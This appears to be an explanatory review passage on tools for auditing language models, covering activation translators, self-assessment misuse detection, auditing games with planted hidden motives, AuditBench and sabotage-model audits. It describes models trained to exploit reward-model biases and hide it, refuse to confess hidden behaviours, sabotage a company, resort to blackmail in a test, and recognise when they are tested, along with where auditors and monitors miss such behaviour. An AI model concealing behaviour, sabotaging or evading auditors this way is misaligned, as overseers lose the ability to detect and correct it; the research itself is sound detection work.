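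The measure can help someone decide which of two tests looks more realistic, but not work out how often a model recognises either one. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions showed that the model recognised the test, so sampling more tokens could raise the percentage. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure found recognition less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the sample often missed the short passage where it did so.

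### Monitoring conversations

A translator writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Anthropic has a tool for detecting misuse by users that needs less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which has been in use since June 2026. It adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation.

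With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between the system and the classifier, so they don't show how much actual harm either one misses. Zhang and colleagues also report that the system uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

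Even a 1% false-positive rate can create a lot of work for reviewers. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful, a system with the rates above would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The priority score and the explanation can help reviewers decide what to read first. For that purpose, the explanation has to be right about the conversation, but it needn't describe the computation that produced the assessment.

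Self-assessment is a less obvious choice when the worry is that the model itself is hiding something.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can test whether tools detect concealed behaviour by training that behaviour into a model, so that they know what an auditor should find. Anthropic ran such an auditing game in 2025. In earlier versions of the game, sparse autoencoders helped AI auditors find the hidden motive when the autoencoders were trained on the same data as the model, but not when their training data left out the documents that revealed the motive. The autoencoders may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

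Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with their translator. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. It would add chocolate to recipes, for instance. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the motive behind such quirks. The results depended on which training data it could search:

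| Data the auditor could search | Effect of the translator |
|---|---|
| None | Found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% without it |
| All the training data | Found the motive more often |
| Only the early data, which contained the invented documents | No benefit, because ordinary search already worked well |

Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. Auditors also did better with only the early training data than with all of it. When they had all of it, they mostly searched the later data, where they expected to find the cause.

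The translator clearly helped when there was no data to search, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had trained the translator on a layer where earlier work had found features related to reward-model bias. The output of a translator trained on a later layer included references to individual biases but not to reward models. Someone auditing a model with an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable, but it favours tools that provide such evidence.

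### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test with only one planted flaw may happen to favour one tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, producing 56 models in all. Without the training against confessing, models taught through documents revealed their behaviour in response to about 51% of the test prompts. With the more effective method, they did so about 2% of the time, so an auditor would have learned very little just by asking them.

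The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Each percentage below combines 896 investigations:

| Tool in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
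| Having the target write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answers, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Without a helper model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat (34.5% to 35.0%). The helper wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers, so making the techniques easier to use accounted for much of the gain.

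Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% when the researchers had taught the behaviour through documents and used the weaker method against confession. The tools made little difference when the researchers had taught the behaviour through example conversations.

The best tool also depended on the hidden behaviour. With Petri's results, the investigator recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it recognised a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 using chat alone. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on average, yet Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model whose opposition to AI regulation the investigator never found using chat alone. The sparse autoencoder listed features such as "AI governance and oversight", so the investigator knew where to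 look.

The researchers also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, without asking an investigator to use it. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigations. The investigator tended to use a tool only five to ten times before going back to chat, followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour without recognising it as planted. Tests with simulated users are limited in the same way, because a good result doesn't show that an explanation will help a real user.

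Allowing ten guesses is also generous. An investigator who makes nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as successful, but a company would still have to work out which guess to believe.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure closer to the one Anthropic uses before a release. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The sabotage models hadn't been trained in concealment, which makes this an easier test than *AuditBench*. Because the person and the auditor worked together, the result doesn't show how much the auditor contributed.

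### Evaluating explanations that models write

Developers also have to judge written explanations in products, often thousands at a time. *ExCritique*, by Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, reports interviews about this with five research scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two doctoral students. Three of the nine had evaluated only similar outputs, such as translations or summaries.

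The interviewees didn't think a single definition of a good explanation would suit every task. One said, "The definition of goodness therefore depends on the task", although five of the nine considered factual accuracy a useful measure. The same person said they usually looked at only a sample of explanations because they had no time to read them all, and found this unsatisfactory. A professor had people rate a small sample and compared their ratings with automated scores. Another interviewee trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. Similarly, many respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey checked explanations against expert knowledge.

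The researchers then built a tool for examining explanations of answers to questions about pictures. One of its scores is the share of an explanation's claims that a second model finds to be true of the picture. Another is the share of relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions. Suppose a model says a street is safe to cross because the road is empty and the weather is clear. If the second model finds both claims true, the first score is 1. If the traffic light is also relevant and the explanation leaves it out, the second score is 2/3.

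Neither score shows whether the model based its answer on the road or the weather. An engineer would need to know this to find out why the model overlooked the light.

Sixteen researchers and practitioners identified more potentially faulty explanations and scores with the new tool than with a spreadsheet-style display, and felt they understood the scores better. The count included suspected faults, so the higher count doesn't show that they became better at telling real faults from false alarms. Some preferred the simpler display for examining individual cases.

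### Should every tool have a use from the start?

Critics of the pragmatic approach think it could discourage the most important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how people would use their theories. If researchers keep only the tools that do well on current tasks, they may give up on methods that need more time to develop.

The text translator gives this view some support. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, without any auditing task, and the researchers relied on earlier exploratory work to choose the layer for the auditing game. It can also be useful before anyone knows what to ask, as it was with the Russian answers. But sparse autoencoders also learn to reconstruct activations, and they didn't help in the same game, a difference the researchers needed a task to discover.

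DeepMind's team allows curiosity-driven research but recommends a time limit, often about two weeks, before looking for a task that can test the insight. Its members disagree about how much purely exploratory work the field needs, and they accept that some research takes longer. Anthropic's team also still does some basic science. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved method for reading concepts from a model's activations. They judge it by how reliably it reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, which tests the method's accuracy without requiring a particular user.

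A poor result on a present task can also be the user's fault. The investigator in *AuditBench* often gave up on a tool after a few attempts, and a more capable investigator might get much more out of the same tool. A company that has to audit a model next month should still choose whatever works best with its current investigator, but a research group planning its next ten years of work has less reason to drop a tool because today's investigators use it badly.
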